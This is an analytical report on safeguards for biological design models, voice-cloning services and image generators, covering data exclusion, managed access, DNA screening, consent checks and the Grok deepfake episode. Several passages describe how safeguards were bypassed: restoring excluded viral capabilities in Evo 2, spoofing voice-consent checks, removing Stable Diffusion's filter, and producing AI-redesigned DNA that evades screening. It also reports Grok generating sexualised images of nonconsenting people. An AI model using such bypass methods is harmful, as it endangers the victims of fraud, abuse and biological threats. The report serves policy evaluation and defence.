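EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, took this approach with ESM3 in 2024. The model designs proteins from partial descriptions of their sequence, shape and function. The company trained the downloadable version on data from which it had removed viral proteins and proteins from a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It kept larger versions on its own servers. EvolutionaryScale reported that the open model was poor at judging the effects of changes to viral proteins, as intended, but this result applies only to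 the unaltered model.

Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, works on DNA instead of proteins. It was trained on more than nine trillion letters of genetic code and can predict the effects of mutations or write new stretches of DNA. In 2025 its developers published the weights, code and training data. They had left viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi out of the training data to make the model less useful for designing a pathogen. They found that it performed poorly on those viruses.

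Independent researchers then tested how long that weakness would last. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, James Black and colleagues found in 2025 that people with Evo 2's weights could restore some of the missing ability. Boyi Wei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year, and judged that current ways of filtering the data may not be very effective. Excluding data is still an obstacle to casual users, because restoring an ability takes skill, computing power and suitable data. It is weak protection against capable groups, which are also the attackers most likely to be able to make what a model designs.

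Excluding training data can also hinder medical research, because a researcher working on a vaccine may need the abilities that the developer removed. Developers also have to decide which data to exclude. Evo 2's training data kept viruses that infect bacteria, which could help doctors treat antibiotic-resistant infections. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo models to design working viruses of this kind. Pappas covers the wider field in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* and concludes that research is moving faster than regulation.

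If the excluded data are easy to find, somebody can add them back. Restricting access to the most sensitive data would make exclusion more useful, but it would also slow other scientists down. AI News (2026) reports that Google DeepMind is discussing such restrictions with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and gives data about viruses as an example of what might be restricted.

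### Managed access

Another approach is managed access, which keeps a risky tool's useful abilities but has a developer or another body check users before letting them use it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, has proposed that developers apply stricter checks to more dangerous tools. A harmless predictor could stay open to everyone, while users of the most capable design tools might have to prove their identity, institutional affiliation and legitimate purpose.

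The approval form for AlphaFold 3's weights is already a simple version of this, though it mainly separates academic users from commercial ones. A form designed for safety might instead ask what the applicant plans to make, who supervises the laboratory, and whether anyone else will have the files.

GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, is a newer example. OpenAI limits who can use it instead of publishing the weights. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how the company extended access in May 2026 to vetted developers and US government partners working on public health and defence against biological threats. It wants people who defend against these threats to benefit first from powerful models. Google DeepMind has a similar policy. *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), by Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, describes giving trusted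 researchers Google DeepMind's latest systems for designing vaccines and other treatments.

There is little public evidence about how well the vetting works. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluators have mostly tested the ordinary public version of a model and have examined trusted-access programmes less consistently. This gap is significant because trusted access can change a model's risks, and because an approved account is valuable to anyone who can steal or borrow it.

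Vetting also favours people with recognised employers. A researcher at a large American university can easily prove who they are and what they do, but a scientist at a small laboratory in Nairobi may find it harder. Managed access can reduce this unfairness if the checks are free and quick, and if several bodies around the world can vouch for applicants.

### How common safeguards are

Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools, or about 11, had any safeguard. This figure overstates the problem because many of these tools do harmless work that needs no safeguard. Their report's figures for the highest-performing tools are more worrying, because 23% had a high potential for misuse and 61.5% of those were fully open.

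A small university group may have no safety staff and no servers to host a model, so publishing the code is often the cheapest way to share its work. Rules written for Google DeepMind would be expensive for such a group to follow. Hattab adapts a simpler procedure for researchers and their institutions, in which they identify the risk, weigh it against the benefits, then decide and keep reviewing the decision as the project changes.

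Protein designers have also made joint commitments, which more than 170 scientists leading research teams signed in 2024 after a summit in 2023. According to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, signatories must report worrying research practices and buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The Decoder reported that they also promised to keep evaluating the risks of their software.

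The commitments are voluntary, and someone who plans to make a weapon has no reason to sign. They do more to change what careful scientists do. Suppliers that don't screen lose business if a large part of the field refuses to buy from them. A scientist who sees a colleague doing something reckless also has a clear duty to report it. The signatories did not promise to stop publishing design tools, and the Institute for Protein Design released RFdiffusion3 openly the following year. Their approach relies heavily on a later check, when someone turns a design into DNA.

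### Screening DNA orders

To make a designed protein, a laboratory usually orders DNA that encodes it, often from a specialist company. The 2024 commitments therefore call DNA manufacturing "a key biosecurity checkpoint". Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of DNA suppliers, compare orders with lists of known pathogens and toxins. If an order looks suspicious, a supplier can ask who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

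This check works whichever model a customer used, including an open model with no safeguards, and it can stop someone who used no AI. But it is weakening. According to AI News, Google DeepMind has warned that AI can help design DNA that works like a dangerous sequence but is too different from it for current screening to detect.

Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening programs after their developers had updated them to handle AI-redesigned proteins. Two were reliable without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, concluded that the tools work but that the field urgently needs new methods. The test is good evidence that developers can repair screening programs, but it cannot show that repairs will keep pace with later design models or that every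 supplier will install them.

A review should therefore not treat DNA screening as a safety barrier independent of the model. In a hypothetical case, suppliers receive 100 dangerous orders and catch 95 of them. If a new design tool makes such orders harder to recognise and suppliers catch only 80, the number that get through quadruples from five to 20, even though the number of attackers stays the same. A developer who cites screening as a reason to release a model has to check whether the model makes that screening worse.

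Researchers are working on ways to screen DNA orders by predicting what a sequence does instead of comparing it with a list, though Google DeepMind describes this as an open technical problem. The company is also trying to adapt SynthID, its watermark for AI-generated pictures and text, so that suppliers could recognise sequences that came from an AI model. A watermark would help only with models whose developers use one, and many harmless sequences would carry it too. Suppliers could use it to decide which orders to check more closely, but not to determine whether an order was dangerous.

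Every supplier also has to take part, because a determined buyer will look for one that does not screen orders. The Institute for Protein Design wants suppliers to screen and record every synthetic sequence. In the United States, the proposed Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would make screening mandatory, but Congress had not passed it by July 2026.

### General-purpose models that design proteins

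Treating prediction tools, design tools and language models separately made sense when language models mainly answered questions about biology. Reviewers considered whether a chatbot would explain something dangerous, and the risk of new molecules from specialised tools. General-purpose models can now both answer questions and do the work of specialised tools.

In November 2026, OpenAI showed that its GPT-6 models could design proteins using reasoning and ordinary programming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence that some of the designs bound to their targets. According to *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five targets. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, including at least one for each target.

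The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model and predecessor of RFdiffusion3, reported a success rate of 19%. The two figures come from different experiments, so they are only roughly comparable. On a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly lower than RFdiffusion. GPT-6 was also good at modifying existing proteins. When it redesigned the binding parts of six small antibodies, 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still attached to their targets.

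In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. A reviewer would have needed to examine all of these models to understand what made the designs work.

An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already shown that this combination was possible. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports that in tests with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, the model could carry out protein design projects and rebuild biological AI tools from published descriptions. If a general-purpose model can rebuild a narrow tool, restricting downloads of the tool gives less protection.

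OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a protein model that the company developed from a general-purpose one. The Decoder reported that OpenAI did not make the model public. A rule for "language models" might cover GPT-4b micro because it was developed from a general-purpose model, or exclude it because it is used for protein research.

The scope of current law could produce odd results. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce biological risks. This duty applies much more naturally to GPT-6 than to a specialised protein designer, even if the specialised tool is better at a particular dangerous task and anyone can download it. Conversely, if a government required licences for biological design tools but defined them as models trained mainly on biological data, a general-purpose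 model with the same ability would not need one.

A rule based on what a tool can do would avoid both problems. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) proposes an "if-then" approach, in which officials prepare a policy response in advance and it takes effect if a tool reaches a certain hazardous capability. The same threshold could apply to GPT-6, RFdiffusion3, or an AI agent that uses both. The safeguards could still differ, because OpenAI hosts GPT-6 while anyone can download RFdiffusion3.

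That ability is difficult to measure. OpenAI warns in its work on GPT-4b micro that computer tests of protein models often have limited value, because a better score may not mean that the proteins work. For GPT-6.2, it took laboratory tests of 322 harmless designs to find the 35 that bound. Reviewers cannot safely run the same tests on dangerous proteins, so they have to judge a model's most worrying abilities from its performance on harmless ones.

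## Speech generators and voice cloning

A scammer can use a cloned voice immediately, with no later check like the screening of DNA orders. A review of a speech generator therefore must focus on who can clone a voice and how the developer knows that the voice's owner agreed.

### How a few seconds of speech become a clone

OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains how the company's text-to-speech model imitates a speaker. OpenAI trained Voice Engine on recordings paired with transcripts, and the model learned to predict the sounds different speakers would probably make for a given text. To clone a voice, a user supplies a 15-second sample, its transcript, and the new text. The model then uses diffusion to generate speech close to how that speaker would say the new text.

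OpenAI does not retrain the model for each speaker. The same weights can reproduce a hired actor's voice or that of the user's neighbour, depending on the audio sample supplied. The only way for a developer to limit such a model to approved voices is therefore to control which samples it receives. The developer can do that on its own servers, but anyone with a private copy of the weights can choose the sample.

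Even the preset voices in OpenAI's API came from 15-second samples recorded by professional actors. This surprised Willison (2024), a programmer who had built a tool with that API. Customers who picked a preset voice were already using the cloning model with a sample that OpenAI had chosen.

### Family emergencies, false recordings and bank calls

In the "grandparent scam", a caller pretends to be a relative who has crashed a car or been jailed and needs money fast. Criminals did this long before AI by roughly imitating a young person's voice. In *Statement of Justin Brookman*, Brookman (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee about such calls to members of Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products. One member went to the bank for $5,000 and did not believe the teller who recognised the scam, because the voice had sounded so clearly like the grandson's. Another had spent more than 60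 years in law enforcement and intelligence and still believed a caller posing as a nephew.

A third member was not fooled, although the voice sounded exactly right, because the caller did not use "Gramma Beth", the name her grandson always calls her. The chief technology officer of McAfee, a security software company, recommended that families agree on a code word as a similar check.

A clone can also hurt the person whose voice it copies. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, a political consultant and a magician used a commercial tool from ElevenLabs to fake a recording of Joe Biden discouraging people from voting. In Maryland, a school athletic director reportedly faked a recording of the principal making racist and antisemitic remarks, after the two had discussed the director's poor work performance.

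Some banks verify callers by voice, and a good clone might pass that check. The first recommendation in OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) is to phase out voice checks for access to bank accounts and other sensitive information. A bank that stops accepting voices as proof of identity removes this risk whichever model an attacker uses. Families have no equivalent fix because people will keep recognising their relatives by voice.

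Many impersonation scams do not need a cloned voice. If a caller claims to be from the tax office, the victim does not know what that official should sound like, so any believable voice will do. Checking whose voice a customer is copying does not prevent these calls.

### What the fraud figures count

No official figure separates voice cloning from other fraud. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had no specific data on it, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), although people reported more than 845,000 imposter scams of all kinds in 2024. Losses to imposter scams, including calls made without voice cloning, reached $3.5 billion in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure, according to FTC data cited by the Consumer Federation of America (2026).

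*AI is giving hackers an edge* (Bacon, 2026) reports an FBI figure of more than $893 million for Americans' losses to AI-related crime in 2025. Investment scams alone accounted for $632 million that year, according to *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million* (Chowdhury, 2026). If both figures come from the same count, investment scams made up about 71% of the losses, and all other AI-related crime cost roughly $261 million.

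The $261 million is not an estimate of voice fraud either, because it may include crimes that involved no voice and it leaves out investment scams that used a celebrity's cloned voice. Brookman mentions a person who reportedly lost $690,000 after seeing a fake Elon Musk endorse an investment.

The FBI also relies on victims' own accounts. It received more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, according to *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026). Victims who never suspected a cloned voice won't mention one, and some who were fooled by a skilled human impersonator may blame AI.

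Surveys can make voice-cloning scams look much more common than they are when they also count the experiences of respondents' acquaintances. In a 2023 McAfee survey of 7,000 people, a quarter said they had experienced an AI voice-cloning scam or knew someone who had, IT Brew reports. If only 1% of people had experienced such a scam, spread at random, and everyone knew the experiences of 28 others, about 25% would still answer yes, since 1 − 0.99²⁹ is roughly 0.25.

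NBC Miami notes that there is little research on how often scammers use AI in their calls. A developer estimating the added risk of a cloning tool has some idea of what a victim loses, but can only guess how many scammers would use the tool and how much more often they would succeed.

### How OpenAI opened Voice Engine

OpenAI opened the safer uses of Voice Engine first and left cloning until later.

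| Date | Who had access | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | OpenAI staff | Test the model on public and private voice samples |
| September 2023 | ChatGPT users | Hear answers in voices based on professional actors |
| November 2023 | API customers | Turn text into speech with six preset voices |
| Late 2023 to March 2024 | A few partners | Clone voices with the speaker's explicit consent |
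| December 2025 | Eligible customers | Clone voices with newer OpenAI models |
| Late 2026 | All API customers | Create a voice from a written description, while cloning remains limited to eligible customers |

The company began choosing voice actors for ChatGPT in May 2023, with help from talent agencies and casting directors. That summer it also showed the prototype to policymakers in several countries, so some governments knew about its voice-cloning ability months before the public did.

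OpenAI announced the partner tests in March 2024. It had planned to let developers sign up for the cloning API that month but scaled the plan back after thinking further about the ethics, according to Edwards (2024), in *OpenAI Can Re-Create Human Voices—but Won’t Release the Tech Yet*. The company said the tests would help it decide "whether and how" to offer cloning widely.

Partners had to get each speaker's informed consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI watermarked the audio, monitored how partners used the model, and barred them from building ways for individual users to create their own voices. The ban was a sensible precaution, but it meant OpenAI could learn very little from the partner stage about what anonymous customers would upload.

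OpenAI widened access to cloning 21 months after the March announcement. In *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) describes "Custom Voices" for customer support agents and brand characters, and says OpenAI limits them to eligible customers to ensure safe use. Salama's announcement and the current guide both direct applicants to the sales team without explaining what makes a customer eligible.

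That arrangement probably gives some protection, because a company with a contract is easier to trace than someone who signs up with a new email address. But a sales team is an odd choice to judge safety, since it may reject a small charity that poses little danger and accept a large customer that nobody has examined closely.

### Voices made from a description

OpenAI's more open route lets customers create a voice from a written description, without a recording. A customer might ask for an adult in their 30s with a smooth tone and an American accent. An organisation can save up to 100 of these voices. OpenAI forbids customers to request children's voices or imitations of named people or fictional characters, though its guide does not describe how it enforces those rules.

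A description is a poor way to copy a private individual's voice. Thousands of men could fit "a hoarse man in his sixties from Boston", but a relative would expect to hear one particular man. The company warns that the generated voices may not be unique, so one could resemble a real person's by accident. A consent check could not prevent this because nobody supplied a sample.

Voices generated from a written description are more useful for posing as an official than for impersonating a particular person. A scammer could request a calm, middle-aged voice with a local accent and use it for a fake call from a bank. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to check how customers use the voices as well as how they create them.

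### What the consent check proves

For cloning from a recording, OpenAI's check has three parts:

1. The speaker reads a fixed sentence aloud, in one of 16 languages. The English version begins "I am the owner of this voice" and gives OpenAI permission to make a synthetic version. The system rejects any change to the wording.
2. The customer uploads a separate sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to copy.
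3. The system compares the speakers in the two recordings and rejects the request if they do not match.

Passing the check shows that a voice very similar to the one in the sample said the sentence. This is a good defence against somebody who only has a recording found online, because even hours of a person's speech on a podcast are unlikely to include that sentence.

The check doesn't prove that a living person spoke. An attacker could clone the woman's voice with another tool, make the clone read the sentence, and upload the result with a real sample from her podcast. OpenAI's guide does not mention a test for live speech. The check also relies on voice matching, which OpenAI advises banks to abandon. It is weaker than a bank's check because the attacker can supply both recordings, while a bank compares the caller with a recording it already holds.

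An attacker who gets past the check in this way must already have a working clone, which limits what they gain. Suppose the other tool's clone fools 30% of victims and OpenAI's would fool 35%. The failed check then adds only five percentage points to the attacker's success rate. The failure would be more serious if OpenAI's voices were much more convincing than everyone else's.

The check also does not show what the speaker agreed to. The sentence the speaker reads names OpenAI but not the customer or the purpose. An actor who reads it for an audiobook may not expect their voice to be used to sell loans. A speaker whose employer made the request may also have had little choice. The speaker and the customer have to settle these questions in a contract, and OpenAI cannot tell from the recordings whether a fair contract exists.

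Another weakness of a fixed sentence is that a stranger who obtained the actor's consent recording could try uploading it from a different account. Consumer Reports recommends a unique script for each request, which would make an old recording useless.

### People who have lost their voices

Doctors at Lifespan, a non-profit health system in the United States, used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They took the sample from a video she had recorded for a school project. Voice Engine needs only 15 seconds of audio, which helps such patients greatly because few people record hours of speech in case they become ill.

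A patient like her might be unable to read the consent sentence, and no old recording would contain it. The current guide describes no other way for such a speaker to consent. A developer could let a doctor confirm the patient's identity and wishes, but somebody would then have to check the doctor's account. These checks would be expensive for a product with millions of users but manageable for a hospital programme.

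Two of OpenAI's other partners had less need to copy a particular person's voice. Livox makes communication apps for people who cannot speak, and its users wanted natural voices that stayed the same across languages. Dimagi used Voice Engine to coach community health workers in languages including Swahili and Sheng, an informal mixed language popular in Kenya. A preset voice, or one generated from a text description, could meet many of these needs if it handled the languages well. HeyGen does need cloning, because it translates videos while keeping the speaker's voice.

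A developer can therefore restrict voice cloning and keep most of the benefits of synthetic speech. The restriction most affects people who have lost their voices and want to recreate them, and a review should count them separately from customers who just want a pleasant narrator.

### Consumer Reports' test of six products

In March 2025, Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products. Researchers tried to clone the voice of a Consumer Reports employee with each product, using publicly available audio, and easily succeeded with four.

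| Product | Consent step | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo | The customer ticks a box or makes a similar declaration | No technical check of the speaker's consent |
| Descript | The speaker records a consent statement | A clone from another tool could read the statement |
| Resemble AI | The speaker records audio in real time | Playing a recording from a computer got past the check, but the clone was not convincing |

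Four of the products, including Descript, required only a name, an email address or both to open an account. ElevenLabs charged $5 for a custom clone and Resemble AI charged $1, while the others were free. Such small fees do little to deter a scammer who hopes to make $5,000, but Consumer Reports recommended collecting card numbers because they could help investigators find the customer.

NBC News counted five products with easily bypassed safeguards because it included Resemble AI. Consumer Reports counted four, including only products with no technical consent check. Neither number describes the whole market, since the researchers deliberately chose companies with a range of practices. The test also measured whether a stranger could make a clone, not whether the employee's relatives would have believed it over the phone.

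### What the companies replied and changed

ElevenLabs replied that it already screened customers, used a "voice CAPTCHA" and kept a list that blocked clones of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. It was also adding signed records of origin to its audio. The researchers had still cloned their colleague's voice. The list might have stopped the Biden call, but it does not stop someone from cloning a private person's voice, such as a grandson's.

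Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation, which is hard to accept because researchers got past one of them using a computer's loudspeaker. The resulting clone was poor, however, and that supports the company better than its statement does, since a check can still be useful if bypassing it spoils the result.

Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (July 2026) asks the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. UCLA law students prepared the complaint after testing free and paid versions of the company's products. According to the complaint, Speechify did not answer Consumer Reports' questions.

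By then, Speechify's Studio product displayed a script for the speaker to read. Consumer Reports had described only a declaration by the customer, so the company may have added the script after the 2025 test. But the complaint alleges that the software never compared the recording with the script. When the testers played a clip with different words, Studio accepted it, and users could skip the script by uploading a file. Customers see a similar check at OpenAI, but its system is supposed to reject a recording if the words or the speaker are wrong.

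The testers cloned the voices of a private person and Biden, then entered texts based on known scams. In one, a frightened grandchild asked for $5,000 in bail, and in another, a boss needed gift cards. The testers also had the Biden clone repeat the New Hampshire message. According to the complaint, Speechify produced all of this audio without a warning.

A filter for scam scripts might block a screenwriter who needs the grandchild's speech for a film, and a scammer could evade it by rewording the speech or generating it in harmless pieces. Even so, software that accepts a well-known scam script almost word for word lacks an easy precaution.

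The complaint makes two main legal arguments. The first is that the lack of real checks is unfair, because people whose voices are copied may never have used Speechify and cannot protect themselves. The second is that the script is deceptive, because it looks like a safeguard. Here the complaint also contrasts the company's ban on cloning without consent with its advertising, which promised to "clone anyone's voice in seconds".

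These are one side's allegations, and some are better supported than others. Anyone with an account could have repeated the test of the script, so that claim is easy to check. The complaint's claim that Speechify knew about the problem and chose to ignore it is less convincing, because it relies on the company's silence towards Consumer Reports. The complaint also includes little about how stricter identity checks would burden honest users. Speechify began as a tool for people with dyslexia, and some of them might reasonably object to sending a passport scan to a reading app.

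Campaigners want the law to require stronger proof of consent than a ticked box. After its test, Consumer Reports collected more than 75,000 signatures asking the FTC to investigate cloning companies (*More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*). In Britain, Save Our Voices Now wants AI developers to have to prove that a speaker agreed, which would give them a strong reason to keep better evidence.

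### Models that Microsoft and Meta kept back

In January 2023, Microsoft described VALL-E, a model that could imitate a speaker's voice from a three-second sample. That June, Meta described Voicebox, which needed about two seconds. Both companies published papers and audio examples but kept the models private, so neither case was a staged release. Meta gave the risk of misuse as its reason for withholding Voicebox.

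Later in 2023, another developer, a small company called Coqui, published the weights of XTTS, which could clone a voice from about six seconds of audio. Commercial services were already selling the same ability, including the one used to make the Biden call. When Biometric Update covered the Consumer Reports test, it still listed Microsoft among the companies holding back. But Microsoft published VibeVoice later in 2025, and copies of the weights are still in circulation.

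Withholding VALL-E and Voicebox did not keep voice cloning scarce. The companies had also published papers about their methods, which gave other developers a starting point. Withholding the models may have kept the most convincing clones away from scammers for a while, but there is no good way to measure this because outsiders could not compare the private models with the public ones.

Keeping a model private guaranteed that nobody outside the company used it to copy a person's voice without permission. It also meant that no patient could use the model to speak again, and that the developer learned nothing from outside users about how its safeguards would fail.

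OpenAI's approach was better because a few patients benefited and the company could test its rules on real customers. OpenAI also used the delay to warn banks, which was probably more valuable than keeping one more cloning tool off the market. A bank that followed the advice in 2024 would also be protected from people using downloaded copies of XTTS or VibeVoice, which OpenAI's consent checks don't cover.

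## Image generators

In 2022, three developers finished powerful models for turning written descriptions into pictures, all within five months of each other. OpenAI gave people access to DALL·E 2 a few at a time, Google kept Imagen private, and Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. Later models could also edit photographs of real people, which made the worst misuse much easier.

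### Three releases in 2022

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April and at first gave access to no more than 400 people, about half of them its own employees. It had removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data, and it asked early users not to share realistic faces while it studied the model's biases. In May, after users had made 3 million images, OpenAI reported that its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images people downloaded or shared. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations, or at most 15 per 100,000 images. OpenAI then began admitting up to 1,000 people a week.

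In July, OpenAI started inviting a million people from the DALL·E 2 waiting list. By then it was rejecting uploaded photographs with realistic faces and requests for pictures of public figures. It lifted the ban on uploading faces in September, saying that its filters had improved and that users had good reasons to edit pictures of people. One user, a reconstructive surgeon, was helping patients visualise results. Nine days later, OpenAI abolished the waiting list. Stable Diffusion had been public for about a month, so competition may also have influenced the timing, though OpenAI didn't give it as a reason.

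Google described Imagen in May 2022 but declined to release the code or a public demonstration. It was worried about misuse and about the training data, part of which came from a collection known to contain pornography and racist slurs. In its own checks, Google found that Imagen tended to give people lighter skin and to portray professions according to Western gender stereotypes. That November, the company let the public try Imagen in an app that could only design cities and cartoon monsters. The app was a very safe first stage, but Google could learn almost nothing from it about how the public would react to Imagen's pictures of people.

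Emad Mostaque of Stability AI argued that the public, not a few companies, should control such a powerful technology. The company published Stable Diffusion's weights in August, after they had leaked. The release included a filter for sexual images and a licence that banned harmful uses.

### What people did with Stable Diffusion

The filter was easy to remove. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* gave little indication of what it caught, and the entries for the developer, language and licence all read "More information needed". Javier Rando and colleagues at ETH Zurich investigated the filter themselves that autumn and found that it compared each picture with 17 sexual concepts.

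People also trained the model to depict new faces. In August 2022, Google researchers published DreamBooth, a method for training an image generator to depict a particular person, pet or object from about three to five pictures. Programmers adapted it to Stable Diffusion within weeks. By 2025, Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute had found almost 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of specific people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the variants depicted women.

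Stability AI tried to correct the problem in November 2022 by removing most sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Users complained that the new model was worse at drawing people, and the company loosened the data filter two weeks later. Anyone who disliked version 2.0 could still use the earlier weights.

Some users made sexual images of children. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, examined a dark-web forum where users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts judged nearly 3,000 of them illegal. The charity noted that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where nobody would detect them. The same year, David Thiel at Stanford found links to more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B, the dataset from which Stability AI had drawn training pictures.

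Open weights also made outside research easier. Rando's team could reverse-engineer the filter because it was public, which no outsider could have done with DALL·E 2's. Researchers and artists got most of the benefit, while much of the harm fell on the women and children in the pictures.

### Why editing a photograph is riskier

A generator that works only from text can depict a specific person only if it has learned what that person looks like. It may be able to draw a film star, whose labelled photographs are common online, but not "my neighbour Anna". To fake a picture of Anna, a user would have to collect several photographs of her and train a model on them, or find a specialist website.

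To edit a photo with an image generator, a user needs one picture and a short instruction. OpenAI added photo editing to ChatGPT in March 2025 with a model that could "take images as inputs and transform them", according to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). As with voice cloning, the victim of misuse depends on what the user uploads.

Editing a real photograph also makes the fake more believable. If a man alters a holiday photograph of a colleague, her face, the hotel room and the friend beside her are all real, so people who know her may recognise the scene. A list of blocked names doesn't protect her, because he doesn't have to type her name. Photo editing also has no equivalent of the spoken consent sentence that OpenAI requires for a cloned voice, since an ordinary photograph doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to the edit.

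The developer has to judge the picture and the instruction together, because each can be harmless alone but harmful in combination. For example, a user could upload an ordinary photograph of a teenager at a swimming pool and write "Make the clothes smaller," which would be a normal request about a drawing of a doll. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI added a combined analysis of the uploaded image and the prompt to catch malicious edits.

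### Grok's editing feature

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature for its chatbot Grok to Musk's social network X. Users could alter pictures of real people with requests such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). They could do this in a public reply to a woman's own post, and Grok would publish the result there, so a single request both created and distributed the image.

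xAI already allowed more sexual content than its main competitors. It had introduced a "Spicy Mode" in August 2025, TechSpot reports. Neither that decision nor a photo editor would necessarily have led to the abuse, but together they meant that safety depended on Grok recognising real people and refusing to undress them.

Three groups measured Grok's output of sexualized images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) appeared first, on 5 January. The New York Times (2026) published its own count later that month, alongside a larger estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. The CCDH drew a random sample from the 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days and extrapolated, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

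| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | 53% contained people in minimal attire, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
| The New York Times | Grok's image posts over nine days | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 20,000 images, 29 December to 9 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million in total, including an estimated 23,338 of children |

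The percentages differ partly because the groups counted different things. A man in swimming shorts is in minimal attire but may not be sexualised, and AI Forensics' 2% covers young people in any kind of picture. The CCDH's figure for children is much less exact than it looks. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that it comes from 101 images in the sample. With so few images, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the software that judged people's ages will also have made some mistakes.

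The 3 million figure is a count of images, not victims. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that the CCDH did not look at the prompts or original photographs, or determine who had consented. Some pictures will have shown people who asked for them, or people who don't exist, and some women will have appeared in hundreds. But even if only one in ten images showed a real person who had not agreed, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

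Websites that "undress" people in photographs had existed for years, so Grok's users could have done much of this before. In the formula for added risk, the main change was probably the number of people who tried. The New York Times found that Grok's output over a few days exceeded whole collections of sexualised deepfakes from other websites. A reviewer who compared only the quality of Grok's pictures with existing tools' would have missed this change.

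### What X and xAI changed

In X's first response, a spokesperson told the press that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account that admitted to "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes.

On 9 January, X restricted the feature to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical limits on edits that undress people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Requiring payment makes users easier to trace but doesn't protect the women whose pictures they edit. The technical limits addressed the undressing itself, but only on X. Engadget reported that Grok's separate app would still undress real people. The IWF had found sexual images of children aged 11 to 13 that users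 had made with that app, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

The limits also failed in later tests. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when users explicitly told it that those people had not consented.

A few people with holiday photographs could have discovered in an afternoon that Grok would comply with a simple prompt like "Put her in a bikini", so the weakness was probably in how xAI and X decided to launch, not in the available testing methods. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, the team would have struggled to run the tests or delay a launch.

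### How regulators responded

Several countries, including Malaysia, blocked Grok, and some lifted their bans after the companies added safeguards, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). The bans came quickly and gave the companies a reason to act.

The European Union used an existing law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Before deploying functions that could critically change those risks, a platform must also send the European Commission a separate assessment. On 26 January, the Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had done this for Grok. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*,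 an official said that X's changes had not convinced the Commission.

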